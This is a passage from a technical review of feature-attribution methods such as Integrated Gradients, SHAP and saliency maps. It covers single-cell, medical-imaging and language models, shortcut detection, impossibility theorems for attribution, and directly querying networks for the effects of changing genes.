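A baseline of zero expression is common in this field. *RGE-GCN* (2025), which selects genes for detecting cancer, describes it as "the absence of any expression signal". *scMILD*, which finds groups of cells linked to a disease, uses the same baseline with 50 steps. In single-cell data, a zero can mean that the gene is silent or that the measurement missed it. A silent gene can also be informative. Suppose a network distinguishes two kinds of T cell, and only one expresses the gene CD8A. The lack of CD8A may be the best evidence for the other kind, but with a zero baseline it gets an attribution of zero.

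*Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-cell RNA-seq Foundation Models* (2025) uses real cells as the reference. For each cell, it finds the most similar cells that lack the property of interest. It then swaps in their expression values one gene at a time, records how the model's response changes, and averages over the comparison cells. A gene that the original cell doesn't express can receive credit, because the comparison cells may express it.

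In November 2026, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, compared explanation methods on two families of model. scGPT reads gene names together with expression values. Cell2Sentence turns each cell into a list of gene names, sorted from highest to lowest expression, and feeds the list to a language model. The test alters genes in order of attribution, once from the top of the ranking and once from the bottom, and measures how much more the output suffers in the first case. Only scores within a column are comparable:

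| Method | Cell2Sentence (Pythia-410M) | Cell2Sentence (Gemma2-2B) | scGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, better version | 1.283 | 1.085 | 5.140 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.160 | 0.068 | −1.576 |
| Gradient × input | −0.600 | −0.121 | 0.268 |
| Random order | 0.013 | 0.005 | −0.008 |

Integrated Gradients nearly matched the best method on one single-cell model and barely beat a random order on another. On scGPT it did so badly that reversing its ranking would have scored +1.576. A good result on one of these models therefore doesn't show that the method will be reliable on another.

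Rezaei Jafari and colleagues therefore used layer-wise relevance propagation for the rest of their work. It ranked known marker genes, which biologists use to identify cell types, higher than ranking by expression level did. For blood cell subtypes, its attributions also agreed better with known markers when the model's prediction was correct.

The attributions also showed signs of a possible shortcut, a cue that helps a model predict without reflecting what the task is about. In Cell2Sentence, most of the relevance fell on the first genes in each list. Those genes have the highest expression and may well be informative, but a language model could also give more weight to early words regardless of what they are. The attributions alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Reordering the same genes would test this more directly, although it would give the model lists unlike those it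 learned from.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues simulated cells with 128 genes and a known regulatory network, then trained a model to predict the effect of perturbing one gene. They tested whether attributions identified the genes that the perturbed gene regulates directly. To imitate a laboratory with limited knowledge, they revealed the true links only among the six genes that responded most to each perturbation.

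The attributions clearly beat two simple controls, one with random target genes and one that mixed up the perturbations. But they did not do significantly better on the true network than on rewired networks in which every gene kept its number of incoming and outgoing links. They identified genes that respond strongly but did not show which of these were direct targets. A study with only the simple controls would have reported a success. When all the links were revealed, one type of attribution did modestly better on the true network than on the rewired ones. The weak results may be partly due to the model, whose average error across all genes (0.855) was larger than that of always predicting the mean response (0.606).

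Attributions from single-cell models have also led to an experimentally confirmed finding. *Scoring gene importance by interpreting single-cell foundation models* used them to search 400 studies for a poorly understood gene program that occurs in severe COVID-19 and sepsis. The search pointed to Kawasaki disease, and serum from Kawasaki patients induced the program in an experiment. Attention weights, which some researchers read as links between genes, look less promising. *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability* (Kendiukhov, 2026) found that they added nothing to simple gene-level features for predicting a perturbation's targets.

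### Images

The best-known examples of shortcut learning come from image classifiers. If most scans of sick patients come from one hospital, a network may learn to recognize that hospital's scanner, or the tag it prints in the corner, instead of the disease. An attribution map can expose this by giving the tag the highest scores. Nobody can inspect thousands of maps carefully, so a method called SpRAy clusters them to find recurring patterns (*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, 2026).

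Inspection works poorly when people can't see the cue. Networks can tell a patient's sex from a brain scan, for example, but clinicians generally can't say how. In December 2025, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, introduced OSCAR, which replaces inspection with a comparison of three networks:

- A is the network under audit.
- B performs the same task but learned from data balanced by sex.
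- S predicts sex.

OSCAR divides each image into regions, ranks the regions by average attribution, and takes each region's median rank over the dataset. If A uses sex as a shortcut, its ranking should resemble that of S by more than their shared resemblance to B can explain. The partial correlation measures this:

ρ_AS·B = (ρ_AS − ρ_AB ρ_SB) / √((1 − ρ_AB²)(1 − ρ_SB²)).

Suppose A and S have a correlation of 0.6. If each has a correlation of 0.5 with B, their partial correlation controlling for B is 0.47, which suggests a shortcut. If each has a correlation of 0.77 with B, their partial correlation is only 0.02.

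Achara and colleagues created a shortcut by training a network on 10,000 chest X-rays, all but 50 of which showed either a woman with fluid around the lungs or a man without it. The partial correlation was 0.91, and it fell toward zero as they added counterexamples. A simpler check, using a classifier to predict sex from a network's internal features, did not reveal the difference because it worked about equally well on the biased and balanced networks. A network can therefore contain information that it doesn't depend on.

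The maps also helped reduce reliance on the shortcut in some networks. In a network that predicted hair color from photographs of faces, giving the implicated regions less weight raised accuracy in the worst-performing group from 21% to 75%. On chest X-rays, the same change raised it from 26% to 30% in one network and slightly lowered it in another.

OSCAR requires labels for a suspected shortcut and aligned images. The 2025 experiments tested sex and gender, not scanners. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the scanner problem by using tissue slides from different medical centers. The evidence for the shortcut and for the tumor was spread widely over the slides, and masking the shortcut regions widened the accuracy gap between groups. Attribution maps have a basic limit here, because when a scanner changes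 the color or texture of the whole image, there is no particular region to highlight.

The 2026 work also sorted images into groups with similar maps, because an average over the dataset can hide a shortcut that affects only some images. In one group of face photographs, the network misclassified nine of the ten most typical images.

Shortcuts are even harder to detect when nobody suspects them. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to rely on a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. Gradient-based methods, including Integrated Gradients, could confirm that a network relied on the tag or stripes if the tester already knew about them. The methods were less effective for the blur, and they sometimes highlighted a cue that a normal network did not use. On images without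 the cue, the maps couldn't reliably distinguish a network that relied on it from a normal one. In a study with 200 participants, none of the explanations helped people who had not been warned about possible shortcuts.

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria tested in November 2026 whether an odd-looking map could warn hospitals of a wrong prediction. They used two networks trained at one American hospital and evaluated 303,768 decisions per network, at that hospital and at sites in California and Vietnam. Their main method was Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to weight the activations of a late layer. For at most 57.5% of findings, the map's highest point fell inside the area that radiologists had outlined, compared with 88.8% for points that other radiologists marked.

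Chapagai and colleagues then measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest and added this measure to an error detector based on the network's confidence. For both networks, the results ruled out an improvement of more than 0.011 in the detector's score, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For one network, after adjusting for confidence, stronger concentration on the chest was associated with slightly more errors at the training hospital but slightly fewer in Vietnam, so the detector got worse when it was applied there. Concentration on the chest is a coarse measure that would miss a shortcut inside the chest. The maps for both networks passed the weight-randomization test, so insensitivity to the trained weights does not explain the poor results.

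In networks that average their last layer over the image before classifying it, the failure also has a mathematical cause. Their class activation map is an exact rearrangement of the class score, so it can't provide independent evidence about whether that score is right.

### Language models

A language model looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token (a word or part of a word). In Llama-3.1-8B, an embedding contains 4,096 numbers, so a gradient method computes 4,096 derivatives per token.

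Let e be a token's embedding and g the gradient with respect to it. Replacing the token with another one, with embedding e′, changes the output by about

g · (e′ − e).

As with DNA, the user can compare the token with the average of all the alternatives, which gives the score g · (e − ē), where ē is the mean embedding of the vocabulary. But the formula is accurate only for small changes to the embedding, and replacing one word with another usually makes a large change. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that gradient methods in general measure sensitivity to tiny changes, which does not predict the effect of the changes people care about, such as masking a word.

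Integrated Gradients needs a starting point for its path to the input, but no embedding means "no word". The zero vector is not a token, and neither are the points halfway between two embeddings. A mask token is a reasonable starting point only for a model trained on masked text, which many language models were not. Deleting the word changes the input's length, so many implementations substitute a placeholder, as *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) notes.

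The user must also reduce each token's thousands of contributions, one per embedding dimension, to a single score. Suppose an embedding has three dimensions, and the contributions are (3, −3, 0.5) for one token and (0.4, 0.4, 0.4) for another. Adding them up gives 0.5 and 1.2, so the second token ranks first. Taking the length of each vector gives 4.3 and 0.7, which reverses the order. The sum preserves completeness and the sign of the effect, but it hides large contributions that cancel out, which the length still reflects.

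Small errors add up in both cases. If each of 4,096 contributions has an independent random error of 0.01, the sum is typically off by about 0.64. A vector of 4,096 such errors also has a length of about 0.64, so even an irrelevant token gets a substantial score.

Tests of Integrated Gradients on language models give very uneven results. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) applied it to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three tasks. The disruption score is low if the model fails without its top-ranked tokens, and the recovery score is high if those tokens restore its performance:

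| Task | Disruption (lower is better) | Recovery (higher is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall (Known 1000) | 9.92 | 24.49 | 14.57 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD v2.0) | 17.92 | 79.53 | 61.61 |
| Movie review sentiment (IMDb) | 81.29 | 92.41 | 11.12 |

The low total for movie reviews may be due more to the task than to the method. A review usually expresses its opinion in many places, so the model can still do well without the most important words. In reading comprehension, the answer often depends on a single phrase.

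Such scores also depend on how much text a method marks as important. If one method gives high scores to 80% of the tokens and another to 10%, keeping only the high-scoring tokens leaves the model with far more text under the first method. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) therefore compares methods at equal amounts of retained information. In this comparison, some methods find a small set of tokens that is enough for the prediction, some find most of the evidence, and some spread their scores across many tokens without selecting much.

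*DMDIntel* (2026) describes Integrated Gradients as too selective on hate speech. Masking its top tokens caused large drops in accuracy, but those tokens were mostly a few explicit slurs, and the method missed words that mattered in context. This may be less of a fault if the classifier itself relies on slurs, because a faithful ranking would then contain little else and would usefully expose that reliance.

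When a language model solves a math problem in steps, the final number may depend mostly on the step just before it. Explaining only the final token then gives too little credit to the original question. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) links the attributions of successive tokens in a graph to include influence that passes through the intermediate steps. On Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B, this beat attribution without the graph in all 40 tests on two question-answering datasets, by 11% on average and 30% at most. On math problems, it improved results by an average of 16% across four models.

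### Which failures are shared

Attribution can fail in all four kinds of model when it uses gradients at inputs that don't occur in real data, such as fractional DNA letters, cells that express no genes, half-darkened photographs and vectors between words. More training data of the usual kind won't fix this, because it won't include such inputs. All four can also learn shortcuts. For example, a single-cell model can rely on a gene's place in a sorted list, much as an X-ray classifier can rely on a hospital tag.

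The other failures each affect only some kinds of data or model. Subtracting the mean gradient works for DNA because the four numbers at a position must sum to 1, and it should work for one-hot protein and RNA sequences for the same reason. Pixels, expression levels and genotype counts have no such constraint. Confusion between a gene's expression and its position arises only in models that sort the genes. Shortcuts that have no location are mainly a problem for images, where people read attributions as locations. The choice between summing and measuring length arises from the use of embeddings, so it affects scGPT, which turns every gene into a vector, as well as language models.

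## What a score says about changing a feature

People who see a positive attribution for a gene usually conclude that raising the gene's expression would raise the predicted risk. They take a score of zero to mean that the gene has no effect. Neither conclusion follows from Integrated Gradients, as four functions of a single feature t show. The baseline is 0 and the input is 1:

| Function | Score | Slope at the input | Change in output if t rises to 1.1 |
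|---|---|---|---|
| f(t) = t | 1 | +1 | +0.1 |
| Rises to 1.5 at t = 0.75, then falls through 1 at t = 1 | 1 | −2 | −0.2 |
| Rises to 1 at t = 0.5, then stays flat | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rises to 1 at t = 0.5, then falls through 0 at t = 1 | 0 | −2 | −0.2 |

With one feature, completeness requires the score to equal the change in output, f(1) − f(0). The score doesn't depend on how the function behaves between those two points or just beyond the input. The first three functions therefore all score 1, even though raising the feature increases the first one's output, lowers another's and leaves the third's unchanged. The last function scores zero, even though it is as steep at the input as any of the others.

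The sign of a score can be misleading even in a linear model. Suppose a gene has a weight of 2 and the baseline is the average patient, at 0. A patient with a value of −1 gets a score of −2 for this gene, yet raising its expression would raise the output. Dividing the score by the patient's difference from the baseline, −1, gives back the weight of 2, but only because a linear model has the same slope everywhere.

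### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that the problem extends well beyond Integrated Gradients. They treat reading an attribution as a hypothesis test. The user picks an input x, a feature j and a distance δ, and asks how the output behaves as that feature moves between xⱼ − δ and xⱼ + δ. To test whether an image classifier relies on a watermark, for example, the user compares the null hypothesis that the output stays constant over this range with the alternative that it varies significantly. For recourse, which means changing a decision by changing one's features, the two hypotheses are that the output rises with the feature and that it falls.

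A test is any rule that turns the attributions into a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. Its specificity is the probability of not rejecting a true null, and its sensitivity is the probability of rejecting a false one. A user who ignores the attributions and rejects 30% of the time at random has a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3. Any such guessing gives a sum of 1. The theorem states that for every complete and linear attribution method, and every test based on it,

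specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Linearity here means that if a model sums a separate function of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear.

The theorem assumes that the class of possible models includes piecewise linear functions, which ReLU networks can represent. It also assumes that some baseline values lie outside the range the user is asking about, so that the function can change between the baseline and that range.

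The proof relies on the freedom to choose the model's outputs farther than δ from the input. For example, with an input of 1, a baseline of 0 and δ = 0.2, the model could follow the falling line 2 − t between 0.8 and 1.2. The feature gets a score of 5 if the output at the baseline is −4 and a straight line connects it to the value 1.2 at t = 0.8, because the output at the input is 1 and the score is 1 − (−4) = 5. The same construction works if the line through the input point is rising or flat, and it can combine any score with any local behavior. For 2,000 genes, the model can be a sum of 2,000 such functions, one per gene. Linearity then allows each gene's score to be set separately, so the other 1,999 scores don't help predict a gene's local behavior either.

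A model that is constant near x and a model that varies there can therefore have identical attributions. Any test based on the attributions must reject with the same probability p for both. Its specificity is at most 1 − p and its sensitivity is at most p, so the two sum to at most 1.

In this theorem, "no better than random guessing" describes the worst case, because specificity and sensitivity are guarantees that must hold for every model in the class. Someone who sees only the scores, and knows only that the model is a neural network, has no guarantee of doing better than random guessing. The theorem doesn't imply that people who read attributions are wrong half the time about the networks they actually train.

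### Whether more scores would help

Collecting scores from many patients does not necessarily solve the problem. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, start from all the models a user considers possible and keep those that match the observed prediction. They call an explanation informative if it further restricts the predictions these models could make on other randomly drawn inputs. For differentiable functions with no limit on how fast the gradient can change, a gradient explanation is uninformative, because one can alter any such function in a tiny neighborhood of x to produce the observed gradient without changing its predictions on the other inputs. The same is true for any finite number of points, so even a thousand gradients add no information about the model's predictions elsewhere beyond what its predictions at those points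 already provide.

That standard is demanding because it counts only what a user can exclude with certainty. A guarantee about average effects is easier to get, but researchers' usual practice of averaging absolute SHAP values over a dataset and dropping the features with small averages doesn't provide one. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) constructs a function of two features, with all the data on a ring, in which one feature has a SHAP value of zero at every data point even though the output clearly depends on it. SHAP combines feature values from different samples, so it evaluates the function off the ring, where its values can hide the dependence.

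They propose shuffling each column of the data separately before computing the SHAP values. A small average SHAP value over the shuffled data does justify dropping the feature, even with the common KernelSHAP approximation. For gene expression, shuffling breaks every correlation between genes, so a gene might keep a high score because of its effect on profiles that no patient has. When the aim is to discard genes, this error is the safer one because it leads to keeping too many.

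### What the theorem leaves standing

All these negative results depend on how flexible the model may be. If the user knows the model is linear, one prediction and one gradient determine it. For SHAP on decision trees, Günther and colleagues prove that the values are uninformative when the trees can be arbitrarily deep and informative when their depth is limited. A tree of depth 3 has at most eight different outputs, so it has little freedom to behave arbitrarily elsewhere while still matching an explanation.

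The plain gradient is also correct for very small changes, because that is what a derivative measures, but it doesn't show how small they must be. In the earlier ripple example, the output stops rising once x₂ has increased by 0.0016. If the slope for a gene is known to change by at most β per unit, the gradient g gives the right direction for any change smaller than 2|g|/β. With a gradient of 0.4 and β = 0.5, raising the gene by less than 1.6 units must raise the output. Günther and colleagues conclude more generally that gradients are informative for functions whose slopes are bounded and change at a limited rate, but that a bound on the slopes alone isn't enough.

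Few published rankings come with such a bound. A ReLU network's gradient jumps wherever a unit switches on or off, so no finite β applies across a switch. Günther and colleagues suggest telling users about the model's complexity or local stability along with the explanation. They add that an explanation must be informative to be useful, but that this is not sufficient. Uninformative explanations, they say, can still be a helpful heuristic for exploring data or debugging code.

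### Do trained networks behave this badly?

One objection is that the functions in these proofs are not trained networks. Training might favor networks that are nearly linear around real patients' data, in which case attributions could predict the effect of a change quite well.

Bilodeau and colleagues offer a theoretical answer and an experimental one. In theory, for every model that a test gets right, they can construct an equally simple model that it gets wrong. A user with no reason to think either model is more likely therefore gains nothing, on average, from the test. The test's usefulness then depends on which models training favors, which only experiments can settle.

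In experiments, Bilodeau and colleagues repeatedly trained neural networks on real data to high accuracy and computed SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores for various features. They then tested whether the scores could be used to tell how a network's output changed when a feature changed. Some tests were about whether the output rose or fell, for example in networks that predict wine quality. Others were about whether it varied at all, for example in classifiers of small photographs. The tests' sensitivity and specificity were close to what random guessing would give. Some tests were right more than half the time, but guessing can be too when one answer is more common. If the output varies with 80% of the features, always answering "it varies" is right 80% of the time.

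Gradient-based scores can be more accurate in other trained networks. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) used networks whose wiring follows the fruit fly's visual system, with 604 classes of connection between cell types. Dhawan intervened on every class in turn and compared the measured effects with a gradient-based score. When the intervention replaced a connection's signal with its average from other movies, and the score was computed for the same replacement, the rank correlation between score and effect was 0.872. When the score was instead computed for setting the signal to zero, its correlation with the same measured effects was only 0.126. The mismatched score still identified the important connections nearly as well (0.933 against 0.970, where 0.5 is chance), but it ranked the rest very poorly.

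*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) reports good agreement in language models too, for features that a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, extracts from the model's internal activity. For nearly all the pairs tested, the attribution had the same sign as the measured effect of a small intervention.

These results are compatible with the near-chance results from Bilodeau and colleagues. In both favorable cases, the score estimated the effect of a small change or of the same change that the researcher then made. Integrated Gradients with an average patient as the baseline describes the change from that average to a patient's actual profile, but people use it to predict what happens when that profile changes to something else. The favorable studies also scored internal connections and features, so they don't show how well input attributions predict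 the effect of changing a gene.

### Why good advice can be unstable

*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves a limit that applies even to attribution methods designed only to guide changes. Suppose a person can move their features by at most a distance δ and wants to improve the output by some amount. An attribution is recourse sensitive if it points in a direction that achieves this whenever such a direction exists. It is robust if it changes continuously with the input, so that nearly identical people get nearly identical explanations. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, there is always a continuous model for which no attribution method can have both properties.

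The conflict arises even for f(x) = x². Suppose a user wants to raise the output by 0.5 and can move x by at most 1. If x > 0.25, only moving right works, and if x < −0.25, only moving left works. Between those points, either direction works. A recourse-sensitive attribution must therefore be negative for x < −0.25 and positive for x > 0.25, so if it is continuous, it must be zero somewhere in between. A score of zero gives the user no direction, even though moving either way would succeed.

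SmoothGrad, which is continuous, gives 2x here. At x = 0 it returns zero, although moving by 1 in either direction would raise the output by twice the required amount. Integrated Gradients can give the wrong direction. For f(x) = exp(−x²) with a baseline of 0, its score is f(x) − 1, which is about −0.98 at x = 2. Lowering the output from there with a move of at most 1 requires moving right. Following the negative score to the left would raise the output.

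This matters for the input-noise test of stability. If a gene is harmful at both high and low levels, two patients on either side of the safest level need opposite advice, however similar they are. A sudden change in the attributions between them is then correct, and a method that smooths it away makes the ranking less useful for choosing an intervention. (The theorem in *The Attribution Impossibility* is about a different conflict, between models that use correlated features differently.)

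Fokkema and colleagues give priority to recourse when the two goals conflict, and suggest several ways to reduce the conflict. One is to report every direction that works instead of a single vector. Another is to restrict the models so that the acceptable inputs form a convex set. Each person then has a unique nearest acceptable point, and the direction to it changes continuously. A change of variables can also help, since x² is linear in the new feature z = x². None of these is easy to apply to a network with 2,000 genes, although reporting both directions for a single gene is simple.

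### Querying the model directly

A researcher may want to know how one patient's predicted risk would change if SPP1 fell by one standard deviation. They could use Integrated Gradients with a baseline identical to the patient except for the lower SPP1 value. All the other genes would score zero, and by completeness SPP1 would score f(x) − f(x′). But they could get the same number without gradients by running the network once on the altered profile and subtracting the result from the original prediction.

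Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct evaluation once the user has defined the task. For the survival networks, it could go as follows:

1. **Name the question.** State the patient, the gene, the output, the range of change and the smallest effect that would matter. For example, does the risk score move by at least 0.2 if this gene moves by up to one standard deviation either way?
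2. **Decide what happens to the other genes.** Holding them fixed isolates the network's response to this gene. Moving correlated genes along with it is closer to how real tumors differ, but the result then belongs to the whole group.
3. **Change the gene and run the network** at several values across the range.
4. **Keep the whole curve.** It shows whether the output rises, falls, turns around or stays flat, which no single score can do.
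5. **Repeat** for other patients and for networks trained with other seeds.

The number of values needed depends on how steep the function can be. Suppose the risk score changes by at most L per unit of expression, and somewhere within a distance δ it differs from its original value by at least ε. It must then differ over a stretch at least ε/L long. With L = 1, ε = 0.2 and δ = 1, the stretch is 0.2 units long, so at least one of ten new queries spaced 0.2 apart is certain to fall in it. Random queries would each have at least a 10% chance of falling in it, and 29 of them would all miss it less than 5% of the time. If the gene has no effect, every query returns the original output, so there are no false alarms. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a guarantee of this form, with a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity that approaches 1 as the number of queries grows. The guarantee requires a value for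 L, because without one a narrow spike between two queries could go unnoticed.

For 2,000 genes, the counts are:

| What changes | Queries per patient | Queries for 918 patients |
|---|---|---|
| One gene at a time, 10 values each | 20,000 | 18.4 million |
| Every pair, one combination each | 2.0 million | 1.8 billion |
| Every pair, 10 × 10 combinations | 200 million | 184 billion |

The survival network has about 0.7 million weights, so 18.4 million runs take roughly 26 trillion arithmetic operations. A modern graphics processor can do that in well under a minute. The largest count in the table would take ten thousand times as long, which is hours or days depending on the hardware. For single genes in a network of this size, then, computing time is no reason to infer the effect of a change from an attribution.

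Pairs matter when genes can substitute for each other, because changing one at a time then misses both, as with duplicate binding sites in DNA. If the output is 1 when either gene is active and 0 when neither is, the interaction in a patient with both active is

f(both silenced) − f(only A silenced) − f(only B silenced) + f(neither silenced) = 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1,

whereas it would be zero if the effects simply added up.

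Half a million genetic variants form more than 100 billion pairs per person, so testing them all is impractical. Some algorithms instead alter many features at once and infer the interactions from the combined results. *SPEX* (2025) does this with a sparse Fourier transform, which is efficient if only a few interactions matter. According to *ProxySPEX* (2025), an earlier framework for scoring interactions could not handle more than about 20 features, while SPEX can handle about 1,000. That is still too few for 2,000 genes, though a researcher could group correlated genes first. Attributions can also suggest which variants to query, but a low score doesn't prove that a variant has no effect.

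### From the model to a cell or a patient

A query shows how the network's output changes when someone edits its input. In a cell, silencing a gene also changes the activity of the genes it regulates, and the cell may compensate in ways that are absent from the training data. The network may also use a gene only as a sign of something else. If it uses a cell-division gene as a measure of how fast a tumor grows, lowering that gene's input value lowers the predicted risk, even if silencing the gene would not slow the tumor. The suppressor variables that Haufe and colleagues warn about are a more extreme case, since they may have no association with the disease.

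Training a model to predict the effects of altering genes has not reliably closed this gap. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five single-cell foundation models and two other deep-learning models on changes to one or two genes. None predicted the resulting gene expression better than deliberately simple baselines. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* describes the common practice of setting a gene's expression to zero in such a model and recording the predicted response. It cites many benchmarks with similarly negative results and several newer ones in which foundation models do better on other measures, and concludes that "the jury is still out". A survival network is even less suited to the task, because its training data contain no interventions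 on genes.

Testing whether a gene affects the disease therefore requires an experiment, and direct queries to the network can help design it. A researcher could choose ten genes for which lower expression clearly reduces the network's predicted risk, and ten others with similar expression levels for which the prediction barely changes. Silencing each of the 20 in tumor cells would test whether the network's response to a gene predicts the cells' response. Without the comparison genes, a few successes would be weak evidence, because many genes slow cell growth when silenced.

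Researchers can't measure patients' survival in a dish, so they measure a substitute such as growth or drug resistance. A gene that passes the test affects that substitute in those cells. Finding out whether acting on the gene would help patients live longer takes animal studies and, eventually, a randomized trial.
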